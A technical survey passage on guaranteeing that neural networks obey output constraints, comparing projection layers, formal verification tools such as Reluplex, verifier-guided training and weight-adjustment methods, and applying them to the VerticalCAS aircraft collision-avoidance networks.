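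The correction can switch on abruptly at the edge of a region. Suppose an upper limit of 43 °C applies when the input x is 0 or greater, and the network returns 60 °C on both sides of x = 0. The corrected output is 60 °C just before x = 0 and 43 °C at x = 0. The safe predictor's output would fall smoothly to the permitted range before x reached 0, even with untrained weights.

Training can make the jump small. If the target is continuous and obeys the rule, the target is at most 43 °C at the edge. A network within 0.1 °C of the target then outputs at most 43.1 °C there, so the layer lowers the output by at most 0.1 °C. The approximation theorem therefore allows arbitrarily small jumps, but a network that is half-trained or inaccurate near the edge can still have a large one.

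A designer who needs continuity with any weights can relax the limit gradually outside the region:

b^u(x) = 43 + s · d(x, A₁)

where d(x, A₁) is the distance to the constraint region and s is a chosen slope. With s = 10, the limit is 48 °C at a distance of 0.5. The limit is now continuous, and so is the output. But the model can no longer learn a target that rises above 43 °C faster than the limit does. The safe predictor has no such ceiling outside the region, because its unconstrained predictor can return any number.

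### Gradients behind a projection

A projection can cause the gradient saturation described earlier. If the heater's limit is 43 °C, the right answer is 40 °C and the network returns 47 °C, the projection lowers the output to 43 °C. Slight changes in the weights don't alter that output, so this example gives no training signal. With several outputs, the signal vanishes only if the projection cancels the entire change that would reduce the loss.

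Min and Azizan reproduced the problem with a two-output network and the rule y₂ ≤ 0.9. Training on one example with a learning rate of 0.01 got stuck, but either adding a second example or raising the rate to 0.1 fixed this. They expect the problem to be rare when training uses batches of examples. As an extra precaution, they suggest starting training without the layer and penalizing violations instead.

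The soft-radial projection of Schneider and Kuhn avoids this complete loss of signal by sending different raw outputs to different permitted outputs. The designer picks an anchor u₀ inside the permitted set. If the raw output u is outside, q(u) is the point where the line from u₀ to u crosses the boundary, and otherwise q(u) = u. The layer returns

p(u) = u₀ + r(‖u − u₀‖²) · (q(u) − u₀)

where r is a smooth function that starts above 0 and rises towards 1 without reaching it. For the heater, take u₀ = 36.5 and r(ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(2 + ρ). A raw output of 47 then becomes 42.94, and raising the raw output by one degree raises the result by about 0.01 °C. This is a weak signal, but it isn't zero. The layer also shifts outputs that were already permitted, for example from 40 to 39.75, and the network has to learn to compensate.

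In exact arithmetic, the output is always strictly inside the set. The main theorem shows that the map is one-to-one and reaches every interior point. Where the map has a derivative, it therefore creates no false stopping points, so if the loss is convex and its gradient with respect to u is zero, the output is the best one in the set. As with the sigmoid, the layer cannot output a point on the boundary. Schneider and Kuhn tested the layer on tasks in which a network makes decisions and training minimises their cost. They report particularly good results for investment portfolios and much shorter running times than layers that solve an optimisation problem.

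Their definition uses one fixed set. If the set changes with x, the designer would also need an anchor inside the set for each x. The midpoint works for an interval, but finding an anchor in a polytope may require solving a small linear program for every input.

### More inequalities than outputs

Suppose each of two heating elements may draw at most 1 kW and both together at most 1.5 kW. All three limits can be met at once, but the rows of A can't be independent because there are three of them and only two outputs. One could replace A⁺ with the more general Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which exists for every matrix. But for a raw output of (2, 2), the formula would then return (0.83, 0.83), which totals 1.67 kW and exceeds the combined limit.

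CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues, handles any number of linear inequalities. If the raw output satisfies them all, the layer returns it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer takes every combination of up to n_out inequalities, treats them as equations and moves the raw output to a point that solves them. It then discards the points that violate any inequality and returns the remaining point closest to the raw output. In the example, there are six combinations, and three of the resulting points satisfy every inequality. These are (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the layer returns the first. If the inequalities are compatible, at least one point always remains, because a polytope has corners or, if it has none, edges or faces on which some of its inequalities hold as equations. The guarantee is therefore exact and doesn't require a rank condition.

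When the equations have more than one solution, a second trained network selects one. It could move (0.75, 0.75) along the line y₁ + y₂ = 1.5 to (0.95, 0.55) if this reduced the loss. If it pushes the point past the end of the permitted edge, only the two corners remain. A raw output of (2.01, 2) then gives (1, 0.5), while (2, 2.01) gives (0.5, 1). Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that CAffNet can produce such jumps. Their approximation theorem assumes that A(x) and b(x) are continuous, so it doesn't directly cover a limit that jumps at the edge of a region.

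Zhao and colleagues tested CAffNet on small optimisation problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. On 1,000 test problems it had no violations, and its average objective value was −0.343, close to the −0.349 of a conventional solver. HardNet, trained with an added penalty, violated 99.98 percent of the equations, by up to about 0.014. The comparison favours CAffNet because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose problems with more constraints than outputs, and HardNet assumes there are no more constraints than outputs. In another of their tests, with one output and four piecewise limits, HardNet violated the limits by up to 0.003. Min and Azizan had avoided violations on a similar problem by combining the limits into a single row.

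CAffNet is also slow. It needed 1.3 seconds for the 1,000 problems, while HardNet needed less than 2 milliseconds. If each equation counts as two inequalities, the layer checks 1,023 combinations per problem. A lighter version checks only 473, the single inequalities and the largest combinations. It gave the same results in about 45 percent less time.

Another test supports training with the layer in place. Zhao and colleagues trained a robot's controller to reach a goal among three obstacles. The robot arrived near the goal without a collision when CAffNet was active during training, but it got stuck near an obstacle when they attached the projection only after training.

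### Layers that stop at a tolerance

Some layers approach the permitted set iteratively and stop after a fixed number of steps. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) computes the nearest point of a convex set this way. It splits the constraints into two sets that are each easy to project onto. For the heating elements, the layer adds a third coordinate for the total power. The first set then contains all points whose third coordinate equals y₁ + y₂, and the second is a box with limits of 1, 1 and 1.5. Each round projects the current point onto the first set, combines the projection with the current point and the raw output, and clips the combination to the box. The layer then uses the clipped point to correct the current point before the next round.

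The layer returns a point from the first set, so equations hold exactly up to rounding, but inequalities hold only approximately. With one choice of settings, a raw output of (2, 2) leads to a total of 1.54 kW after ten rounds, and each further round roughly halves the excess over 1.5 kW. Grontas and colleagues prove that the output converges to the nearest permitted point if some point satisfies the constraints with room to spare, although they call their solutions feasible by design. A designer could get a hard guarantee by tightening the limits slightly, if a proven bound on the remaining error holds for every input.

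Grontas and colleagues ran benchmarks on two problem sizes, the larger with 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. They counted a solution as correct if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective value was at most 5 percent higher than a conventional solver's. By this standard, Πnet solved the vast majority of the 1,024 test problems after 50 passes through the training data. DC3 trained for 1,000 passes but still produced large violations and high objective values, although it ran slightly faster.

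HardNet++ extends the approach to nonlinear constraints, whose permitted sets need not be convex. Goertzen and colleagues replace each constraint with a linear approximation at the current point, take a step and repeat:

y_new = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ · r(y)

Here r(y) is the amount by which each constraint is broken, J contains the constraints' derivatives, and I is the identity matrix. The number ε shortens the steps and ensures that the inverse exists even with more constraints than outputs. For the rule y² ≤ 4, with a raw output of 3 and ε = 0.3, the first three steps give 2.174, 2.010 and 2.0002. The last value is still slightly above the limit of 2.

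Goertzen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the violation shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. Among other conditions, the slope of the squared violation must not change too quickly or flatten out before the violation reaches zero, and ε must be large enough. In the example with y² ≤ 4, ε would have to be above 23, so the theorem doesn't cover the run with ε = 0.3, even though that run converges quickly.

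In the HardNet++ experiment, a network planned ten steps for a simulated wheeled robot that had to avoid an obstacle. Each plan had 50 variables and 80 constraints, and the projection layer ran for 500 iterations. Over 100 starting positions, the plans' objective values were on average 1.4 percent higher than a conventional solver's, compared with 13.6 percent for DC3. But HardNet++ violated the equations of motion by up to 0.058, while DC3 satisfied them exactly. The largest violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.006 for HardNet++ and 0.066 for DC3. These errors are small, but a rule that allows no violations needs a further safeguard.

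### Whether HardNet was first

Min and Azizan describe HardNet as, to the best of their knowledge, the first method that enforces more than one input-dependent inequality while computing outputs efficiently. The construction of Mell and colleagues may have done so earlier. In their example with two overlapping regions, the inequalities depend on the input, and the construction enforces them with four small predictors and no solver.

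HardNet's claim to be the first efficient method therefore depends on what counts as efficient. In the worst case, the safe predictor needs 2^c predictors for c constraints, while HardNet-Aff needs one network and the inverse of a small matrix. But when few overlap patterns occur, the safe predictor also takes little compute to run, so HardNet was not first for region rules of this kind. The claim is stronger for limits that vary continuously with the input, which the safe predictor can't express exactly. HardNet also has an approximation theorem, while Mell and colleagues don't provide one for the safe predictor.

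Min and Azizan don't discuss the 2020 construction or cite the paper. Their appendix on additional related work covers only neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules.

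## Guarantees obtained by adjusting or checking the weights

Safe predictors and projection layers use a fixed formula to map the network's raw output into the permitted set. Other methods adjust or check the weights instead of correcting the output. Most of them produce an ordinary network that runs at its usual speed, but the guarantee starts later, perhaps only after training, and may never be obtained.

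### How Reluplex searches for a violation

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that decides whether a ReLU network obeys an input-output rule. The tool is an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. It searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the constraint region whose output lies outside the permitted set, and proves the rule if it can show that none exists.

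Only the ReLUs in such a network are nonlinear. Each unit has a value b before the ReLU and a value f = max(0, b) after it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes how Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs by treating b and f as separate variables, allowing them to violate f = max(0, b) temporarily, and correcting the violations as it runs.

Take a tiny heater network with one input x between 0 and 1:

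b = 2x − 1, f = ReLU(b), y = 38 + 6f

The rule is that y must not exceed 43. The solver might first propose x = 0.5, b = 0, f = 0.9 and y = 43.4. These numbers satisfy every linear equation, but f should be 0. One possible repair raises b to 0.9, which moves x to 0.95. All the equations now hold, so x = 0.95 is a real counterexample.

If the last layer were y = 38 + 4f instead, a violation would need f above 1.25, but b is never above 1. No repair works, so the solver can split the problem into two cases. If the unit is active, f equals b and y is at most 42. If it is inactive, f is 0 and y is 38. Neither case breaks the rule, so the rule holds. The solver could also have avoided the split by first working out that f can't exceed 1.

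Such bounds matter because every split doubles the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many problems need few splits or none, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

### The ten ACAS Xu rules

Reluplex's test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. The ten rules written for these networks have become the field's standard test. In the table, "clear" stands for "clear of conflict".

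| Rule | Situation | Requirement | Networks checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear" stays within a fixed limit | 45 |
| 2 | Same as rule 1 | "Clear" is not the worst-rated advisory | 45 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Advisory is not "clear" | 45 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower | Advisory is not "clear" | 45 |
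| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear" | 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear" or weak left | 1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear" | 1 |

Checking four rules on all 45 networks and six more on one network each gives 186 problems. A verifier can check rules 3 and 4 as written because it doesn't need the set of permitted outputs to be convex, whereas a safe predictor needs a stricter replacement. Each rule concerns a single advisory at a single moment, so a network that passes all ten could still issue a sequence of advisories that ends in a collision.

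### Where verification tools stand

In 2017, these checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per check. Three of the 13 tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) decided all 186 problems, showing that the rule held in 139 and was violated in 47. The other ten tools solved between 45.7 and 98.9 percent of the problems.

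The leading tools compute guaranteed bounds on the output for a whole region of inputs at once. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem and computes them again. Suppose a network computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x)

for x between 0 and 1, and the rule is y ≤ 1.2. The true output is always 1. Simple interval arithmetic looks at each term separately, finds that each can be as high as 1, and gives an upper bound of 2. With the interval cut in half, the bound is 1.5 on each piece. With quarters it is 1.25 and with eighths 1.125, which proves the rule. The competition's tools use tighter bounds than these, but splitting still matters a great deal. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that looks for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, solved only 92 of the 186 problems.

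The ACAS Xu networks are tiny by current standards, and larger ones are still hard to verify. One benchmark in the competition comes from six image classifiers trained with the aim of making them provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks, and for one classifier it failed to finish 14.33 percent. Difficulty also depends on how the weights represent a function. Another benchmark rewrites a network into one that gives the same outputs, but the same rule is harder to prove for the new network.

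A proof's reliability depends on the program that produced it. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed at least once to supply a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such case, and Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to output proofs, which a separate program could then check.

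Rounding adds another uncertainty because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network runs in finite precision. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a rule only within a small tolerance, so the judges could have to count both one tool's proof of a rule and another tool's refutation of it as correct. The 2026 competition rules test counterexamples against the exact specification on a fixed software version. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results for cases extremely close to a limit can still change with the numerical details of the computation.

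### What a failed check leaves behind

The 47 violated problems count as solved in the competition, but the networks still violate their specifications. A counterexample identifies one bad input, and there are usually others near it.

In the tiny heater network, the solver returned x = 0.95, but the water is too hot for every x above about 0.917. Retraining on x = 0.95 alone could leave part of that range unsafe. Every repair needs a new check, and no theorem limits how many rounds this will take. If a check runs out of time, the network may be safe or unsafe, and there is no counterexample to retrain on.

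### Training against a verifier

ART, by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), puts the verifier inside the training loop. Instead of waiting for a finished network to fail, it uses the verifier's bounds as part of the loss. The loop works as follows:

1. It covers each constraint region with boxes.
2. For each box, it computes bounds that are certain to contain all the network's outputs.
3. It measures how far these bounds extend beyond the permitted set. If the excess is zero, the rule is proven for that box.
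4. It adds the excess to the ordinary loss and takes a training step, which changes the weights to reduce both.
5. It splits the boxes with the largest excess, because smaller boxes have tighter bounds.

Training stops when the excess is zero for every box, which proves that the network meets the specification. In the example with y ≤ 1.2, the excess is 0.8 when the whole interval is treated as one box and 0.05 when it is split into quarters. ART could remove the remaining 0.05 by splitting once more or by adjusting the weights slightly. Unlike a penalty on training examples, this loss covers every input in the region.

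The excess may never reach zero, because the bounds can stay too loose or the rules can conflict with the training data. The number of boxes can also grow quickly, because halving every side of a box with five inputs produces 32 smaller ones. If training stops early, the final weights are still proven to satisfy the rules on the boxes with zero excess, but there is no guarantee for the rest.

Both outcomes occurred in the experiments by Leino and colleagues described earlier. ART made all the ACAS Xu networks safe, with some loss of accuracy. In the vehicle test, however, it left a few rules unsatisfied, so the specification as a whole was not guaranteed.

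### SMLE: a box around an inner layer

ART has to push its bounds through the entire network, so its checks become slower and looser as the network grows. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, avoid this by checking only the end of the network. They divide the model into a backbone h, which can be as large as the designer likes, and a final linear layer g. Between the two, they clip each of the backbone's outputs to an interval:

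F(x) = g(clip(h(x), l(x), u(x)))

Two small auxiliary models, l and u, compute the lower and upper limits of these intervals and are trained with the rest of the model. The intervals together form a box, and every input to g lies in this box, whatever the backbone computes.

To check a rule, a solver searches for an input x in the constraint region and a point in the box [l(x), u(x)] that g maps to a forbidden output. If no such pair exists, the model satisfies the rule. The search doesn't involve the backbone, so the backbone's size hardly affects it. If l and u are linear and the region and the permitted set are polytopes, the search takes polynomial time.

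The check is conservative because it covers points that the backbone may never produce. Suppose the heater's backbone has a single output z, the box runs from 0 to 2, and g computes 30 + 8z. At z = 2 the water would be 46 °C, which is above the 43 °C limit. The check finds this violation even if the backbone's output never exceeds 1.5, in which case the water never gets hotter than 42 °C.

When the check finds a violation, the program changes the weights of g as little as possible to remove it. In the example, this gives 29.4 + 6.8z, which is 43 °C at z = 2. But at z = 0 the water is now 29.4 °C, below the lower limit of 30. The program adds this counterexample to its list and solves for both, which gives 30 + 6.5z. All outputs now lie between 30 and 43 °C. If the program kept only the latest counterexample, correcting the lower limit would raise the maximum above 43 °C again.

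During training, the program makes one such correction after every ordinary weight update. These corrections steer the model towards the rules but don't guarantee that it follows them. When training ends, the program repeats the search and the correction until no counterexample remains or it reaches a set limit on rounds. The model has a guarantee only if no counterexample remains, and Francobaldi and Lombardi have not proven that the procedure converges.

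The auxiliary models l and u also determine how local a rule can be. If they are constants, g receives points from the same box for every input, so a rule that holds for the whole box in one region holds everywhere. If they depend on x, the box can be smaller inside the constraint region than outside it. Francobaldi and Lombardi used linear limits in their main test of region rules and constant limits where the rule applied to all inputs anyway. In a separate comparison on the region rules, linear limits were only slightly more accurate, with an average R² (the share of the variation in the target that the model explains) of 0.819, against 0.814 for constant limits.

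### SMLE's success rate and accuracy

The main experiments covered 54 combinations of task and rule on synthetic data, 75 in time-series forecasting, and 15 in classification with several labels per example. The forecasting rules prevented consecutive predictions from differing by more than a set amount, and the classification rules prevented certain pairs of labels from occurring together. The procedure converged for every model in the study. It needed to store only one counterexample at a time for the linear rules and ten for the label rules.

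Francobaldi and Lombardi compared SMLE with two simpler methods. One corrects the training data to obey the rule, then trains an ordinary network. In the worst cases, this network broke the rule on more than half of the synthetic test examples. The other projects each output onto the permitted set while the model is in use. It never broke a rule, but for the label rules it ran up to about 8,000 times slower than the ordinary network, because each projection requires solving an NP-hard problem.

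SMLE was usually slightly less accurate than these methods, although it did better in some of the label tests. A trained SMLE model also took about twice as long to run as the ordinary network, because the auxiliary models have to run too. Francobaldi and Lombardi measured this difference but describe lower accuracy as the trained model's only drawback.

The success rate is encouraging but rests on limited evidence. In *SMLE*, the extended version, Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024) trained each model only once per task and rule, so the results don't show how much success depends on the random starting weights. They also report that the solver's tolerance can undermine the guarantee. For the label rules, they had to make the corrections slightly stricter than the rule to get consistent results. They leave treating rounding errors rigorously to future work.

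### POLICE: making the network affine in a region

With SMLE, the proof comes after the last training step. *POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) also acts on the weights but gives a guarantee throughout training. It makes a ReLU network affine on a chosen convex region, so the output there is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

A ReLU network is affine on a region if no unit switches between active and inactive inside it. In the first layer, each unit's value before the ReLU is an affine function of the input. If this value has the same sign at all the corners of the region, it has that sign throughout, since every point of the region is a convex combination of the corners.

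POLICE calculates these values at the corners and shifts the unit's constant term if the signs differ. Suppose the region is the interval from 0 to 1 and a unit computes 2x − 0.5. The values at the corners are −0.5 and 1.5, so the unit switches inside the region. Adding 0.5 makes them 0 and 2, and the unit is active throughout. In general, POLICE uses the sign that most corners already have. It then passes the corners through the adjusted layer and repeats the procedure in the next layer, whose input is an affine function of x on the region.

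Affine behaviour makes output limits easy to check, though it doesn't enforce them. The output at any point in the region is a convex combination of the outputs at the corners, so if the corner outputs lie in a convex permitted set, all the others do too. Suppose the limit is 43 °C and the outputs at the two corners are 41 °C and 46 °C. Lowering the constant term of the output layer by 3 brings the whole region within the limit. It also lowers the output by 3 °C outside the region, where training has to compensate.

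The shifts depend only on the weights and the corners, and the program recomputes them at every training step. The network is therefore affine on the region from the start, and ordinary training still works. After training, the program adds the final shifts to the stored constant terms, so running the network takes no extra computation.

The method has two main drawbacks. It needs all the corners of the region, and a box with many inputs has too many. It also rules out any curved function inside the region, even one that would satisfy the rule. The correct temperature might rise and fall several times between 30 and 43 °C, and a safe predictor could follow it, but an affine function can't. Balestriero and LeCun demonstrate the method on small two-dimensional problems, which don't show how much this restriction would reduce accuracy on a realistic task.

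### Several regions and their activation patterns

Shifting the constant terms can fail when there are several regions. Take two inputs and two boxes that don't overlap:

- R₁, where x₁ is between 0 and 2 and x₂ is between 0 and 1
- R₂, where x₁ is between 1 and 3 and x₂ is between 2 and 3

A unit that computes x₁ − 1.5 switches at x₁ = 1.5, which is inside both boxes. Moving the switch to x₁ = 2 takes it out of R₁ but leaves it inside R₂, and moving it to x₁ = 1 does the reverse. The switch is inside neither box only when it is at 0 or below or at 3 or above, and the unit is then in the same state in both boxes.

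If every unit is in the same state in both boxes, the network computes a single affine function on both boxes and everywhere between them, because the argument about corners applies to the smallest convex set that contains both. The designer wanted a separate affine function in each box and no constraint between them.

Ataei, Cheong and Butscher (2025) address this problem in *mPOLICE* by giving each region its own activation pattern, a list of which units are active there. For each layer, they solve an optimisation problem that adjusts the weights as well as the constant terms. In the example, changing a unit to x₂ − 1.5 makes it inactive throughout R₁ and active throughout R₂. The network can then bend between the two boxes and compute a different affine function in each. If the network has a single hidden layer and only this unit differs between the regions, the two functions can differ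 only by a multiple of x₂ − 1.5, so varying them more freely requires several such units.

Their experiments cover regression and classification, as well as non-convex regions, which they approximate with several convex ones. As with POLICE, the trained network needs no extra computation at run time.

Two regions that overlap in more than an edge can't have different activation patterns, because a unit can't be both active and inactive at the interior points they share. They must therefore have the same pattern, which makes the network affine on the smallest convex set containing both. A designer could cut the overlapping regions into separate convex pieces, but each additional piece restricts where the units can switch. Mell and colleagues designed the safe predictor for overlapping rules, and it handles them with much less distortion.

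### Weight updates and running costs

The methods differ most for a model that continues to learn while in use.

| Method | When the guarantee begins | After another weight update | Added cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | When a tool completes the proof | Needs a new proof | None |
| ART | When the excess is zero for every box | Needs a new proof | None |
| SMLE | When the final correction succeeds | Holds if only the backbone changed | About double the running time |
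| POLICE | Before training, for affine behaviour | Holds if the program recomputes the shifts | None |
| Safe predictor | Before training | Holds | Several sets of final layers |
| HardNet-Aff | Before training | Holds | A small matrix calculation |

The entry for SMLE follows from its check, which involves only g, l and u. An engineer could freeze these three after the final correction and keep training the backbone without losing the guarantee. Francobaldi and Lombardi don't test this, and the frozen parts would limit how much the model could improve.

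Verification can also be used in a system that learns in operation. The system would train a copy of its network but keep using the last verified version until a tool had proven the copy safe. When Mell and colleagues published their construction, checks that took hours made this unattractive for frequent updates. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, the best tools now need at most two minutes per rule on a server with a graphics card. However, a copy may still fail. About a quarter of the 186 ACAS Xu checks found a violation, and a system whose copies kept failing would stay safe but stop improving. A safe predictor never has to reject an update for breaking a rule, though an update can still make it less accurate.

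## Safe advisories in the VerticalCAS experiment

Mell and colleagues tested the safe predictor on one realistic problem, the aircraft collision avoidance system VerticalCAS. Julian and colleagues built VerticalCAS for research, basing it loosely on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, and published the code. No aircraft uses it, so the results concern a way of making networks safe, not the certified ACAS Xa system.

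### Five inputs and nine advisories

VerticalCAS describes an encounter by five inputs:

- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the own aircraft, from −8,000 to 8,000 feet
- the own aircraft's vertical rate, from −100 to 100 feet per second
- the intruder's vertical rate, over the same range
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, up to 40 seconds
- the previous advisory

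If r is the horizontal distance and r_v is the closing speed, then τ = (r − 500)/r_v. For an intruder 2,500 feet away and closing at 200 feet per second, τ is 10 seconds.

Each advisory sets a range of vertical rates and the acceleration the pilot should use to reach that range. In the table, g is the acceleration due to gravity.

| Advisory | Required vertical rate (feet per minute) | Minimum acceleration |
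|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | any | none |
| Do not climb | 0 or lower | g/4 |
| Do not descend | 0 or higher | g/4 |
| Descend 1500 | −1,500 or lower | g/4 |
| Climb 1500 | 1,500 or higher | g/4 |
| Strengthen descent 1500 | −1,500 or lower | g/3 |
| Strengthen climb 1500 | 1,500 or higher | g/3 |
| Strengthen descent 2500 | −2,500 or lower | g/3 |
| Strengthen climb 2500 | 2,500 or higher | g/3 |

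The previous advisory limits the next one, so pilots don't receive confusing sequences. After "clear of conflict", only the first five advisories are available. After "climb 1500", the system can issue any advisory except the two 2,500-foot ones.

As in ACAS X, dynamic programming produces a table of scores, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score. Julian and colleagues trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network takes the other four inputs and has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU units. When a collision is imminent and unavoidable, the table tends to advise "clear of conflict", presumably because an alert carries a penalty and can no longer help. For any τ below six seconds, the system therefore uses the advisory for τ = 6 seconds.

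### The path under a single advisory

To decide whether an advisory is safe, one first needs to know where it takes the aircraft. Let v be the own aircraft's current vertical rate, v_lo the rate that the advisory demands and a_lo the minimum acceleration. For a climb advisory that the aircraft doesn't yet comply with, the altitude gained after t seconds is

h_n(t) = ½ · a_lo · t² + v · t, while t < (v_lo − v)/a_lo

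h_n(t) = v_lo · t − (v_lo − v)²/(2a_lo), from then on

The aircraft first follows a parabola and then a straight line. Suppose it is flying level when it receives "climb 1500". The required rate is 25 feet per second, and the aircraft accelerates at g/4, or about 8.04 feet per second squared. It reaches the required rate after 3.1 seconds, when it has gained 39 feet. After ten seconds it has gained 250 − 39 = 211 feet.

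This path is the minimum the advisory requires. The pilot may climb faster, so the aircraft could be anywhere on or above the path. The safe region of "climb 1500" therefore contains only intruders that pass more than 100 feet below the aircraft. In the example, a level intruder with τ = 10 seconds is safe if it is currently less than 111 feet above the own aircraft, which will have climbed over it by then. An intruder 500 feet above is not in the safe region, because a pilot who climbs faster than required could reach it.

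The intruder must also stay clear until the aircraft have passed each other. How long this takes depends on the closing speed, which is not one of the network's inputs. Julian and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the aircraft never regain horizontal separation, and require the intruder to be clear at every moment after τ.

### The chance to correct an advisory

The regions come from Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. They used a theorem prover to show that a system that issues only safe advisories prevents every near mid-air collision in their model of flight. The engineers behind ACAS X found this requirement too strict. Their system is meant to disturb pilots as little as possible, so it often starts with a mild advisory and corrects it later if necessary.

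Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a second, weaker property. An advisory is safeable if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. The check works as follows:

1. Let the pilot follow the advisory for one time step, and calculate the lowest and the highest path that the advisory permits.
2. From the end of the lowest path, apply the strongest advisory in the same direction (a strengthening).
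3. From the end of the highest path, apply the strongest advisory in the opposite direction (a reversal).
4. If at least one of these two continuations avoids the intruder, the original advisory is safeable.

The example with "climb 1500" shows how much this changes. Let the time step be one second, and let the pilot accelerate by at most g/2, a typical limit in Jeannin and colleagues' model. After one second, the aircraft is between 4 and 8 feet higher and climbing at between 8 and 16 feet per second. The strongest advisories now available are "strengthen climb 1500" and "strengthen descent 1500". Working through both continuations for a level intruder gives these altitudes, in feet relative to the own aircraft:

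| τ | Safe under "climb 1500" alone | Not safeable under "climb 1500" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | below −14 | −9 to 87 |
| 6 seconds | below 11 | 16 to 62 |
| 10 seconds | below 111 | none |

With ten seconds left, "climb 1500" is safeable wherever the intruder is. Even if the intruder is 150 feet above, the own aircraft can still reverse and pass below. With six seconds left, "climb 1500" is unsafeable if the intruder is 16 to 62 feet above, and "descend 1500" is unsafeable if it is 16 to 62 feet below. If the intruder is 40 feet above, the system therefore has to choose an advisory other than "climb 1500", and "descend 1500" is still safeable. With five seconds left and the intruder at the same altitude, neither climbing nor descending is safeable.

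The check can reject a safe advisory. It requires a single continuation that works for every way the pilot might comply, whereas the real system can base its next advisory on what the pilot has done. With 6.7 seconds left and the intruder 40 feet above, "climb 1500" fails the check, even though an aircraft that has climbed gently for one second could still descend below the intruder, and one that has climbed hard could still climb over it. Accordingly, Jeannin and colleagues proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety, but not that they are necessary.

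Their proof also assumes that the intruder keeps a constant vertical rate. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) later extended the regions to intruders that manoeuvre. Even then, whether safeable advisories keep real aircraft apart depends on how well the model matches the flight.

Jeannin and colleagues then checked version 13 of the actual ACAS X tables at 648 billion states, which took a cluster of ten computers about eight days. Depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration, the table gave an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one existed in 32 million to 899 million states, or at most 0.14 percent. In one such state, the own aircraft was descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the advisory was to maintain that descent. The strongest later advisory, to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, could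 not separate it from the intruder in time, but an immediate climb would have. In another 11 to 14 billion states, about 2 percent, no safeable advisory existed.

### The counterexamples of 2019

Julian and colleagues used Reluplex, the verification tool described earlier, to search the VerticalCAS networks for the same kind of error. A counterexample is a state in which the network issues an unsafeable advisory even though a safeable one exists.

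Reluplex accepts only linear constraints on the inputs, but the unsafeable regions have curved edges that shift with the own aircraft's vertical rate. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the vertical rates into 100 ranges of 2 feet per second and used the worst rate in each. They then replaced the curves with straight segments and cut each region into slices with one straight upper edge and one straight lower edge. Both approximations slightly enlarge the unsafeable regions, so the search covers all of the original regions.

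This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours. Reluplex found counterexamples for 3,957 of them, or 9.4 percent. (The paper prints 9.14 percent, which doesn't match its counts.) A query returns a single counterexample, so the count is the number of slices with at least one bad state. It doesn't measure how often an aircraft would meet such a state. Reluplex proved that the network makes no such error in the other 38,075 slices.

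In 2,605 of the counterexamples, about two thirds, the network wrongly issued "clear of conflict", according to a sum of the published counts by advisory. When the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the counterexamples were densest at about τ = 7 seconds. Some counterexamples point to serious faults. In one plot, the network issues "clear of conflict" although the intruder is near in altitude and a collision is imminent. Julian and colleagues suggest using such cases to improve both the scoring policy and the network.

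The straight segments don't seem to be the cause of the counterexamples. For the network with "clear of conflict" as its previous advisory, Julian and colleagues ran another 143,048 queries with segments between 0.125 and 2 seconds long, some of which made the regions slightly too large and others slightly too small. They found 1,476 counterexamples with every version. They did not vary the width of the ranges for the vertical rate, so some counterexamples near the edge of a region may still be false alarms.

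Many counterexamples lie at the boundary between two advisories. In the example above, the unsafeable ranges of "climb 1500" and "descend 1500" are separate with six seconds left, touch at about 5.4 seconds, and overlap at five. They touch at the intruder's altitude, h = 0, where the aircraft must not climb if the intruder is a foot above it or descend if the intruder is a foot below. A trained network approximates this boundary and will usually switch advisories a few feet too early or too late. Julian and colleagues conclude that no neural network can satisfy such a requirement in all situations. They propose a weaker requirement, safeable2, which covers only states where at least two advisories are safeable. This would remove many borderline cases, but it would also exempt every state with exactly one safeable advisory, where the choice of advisory matters most.

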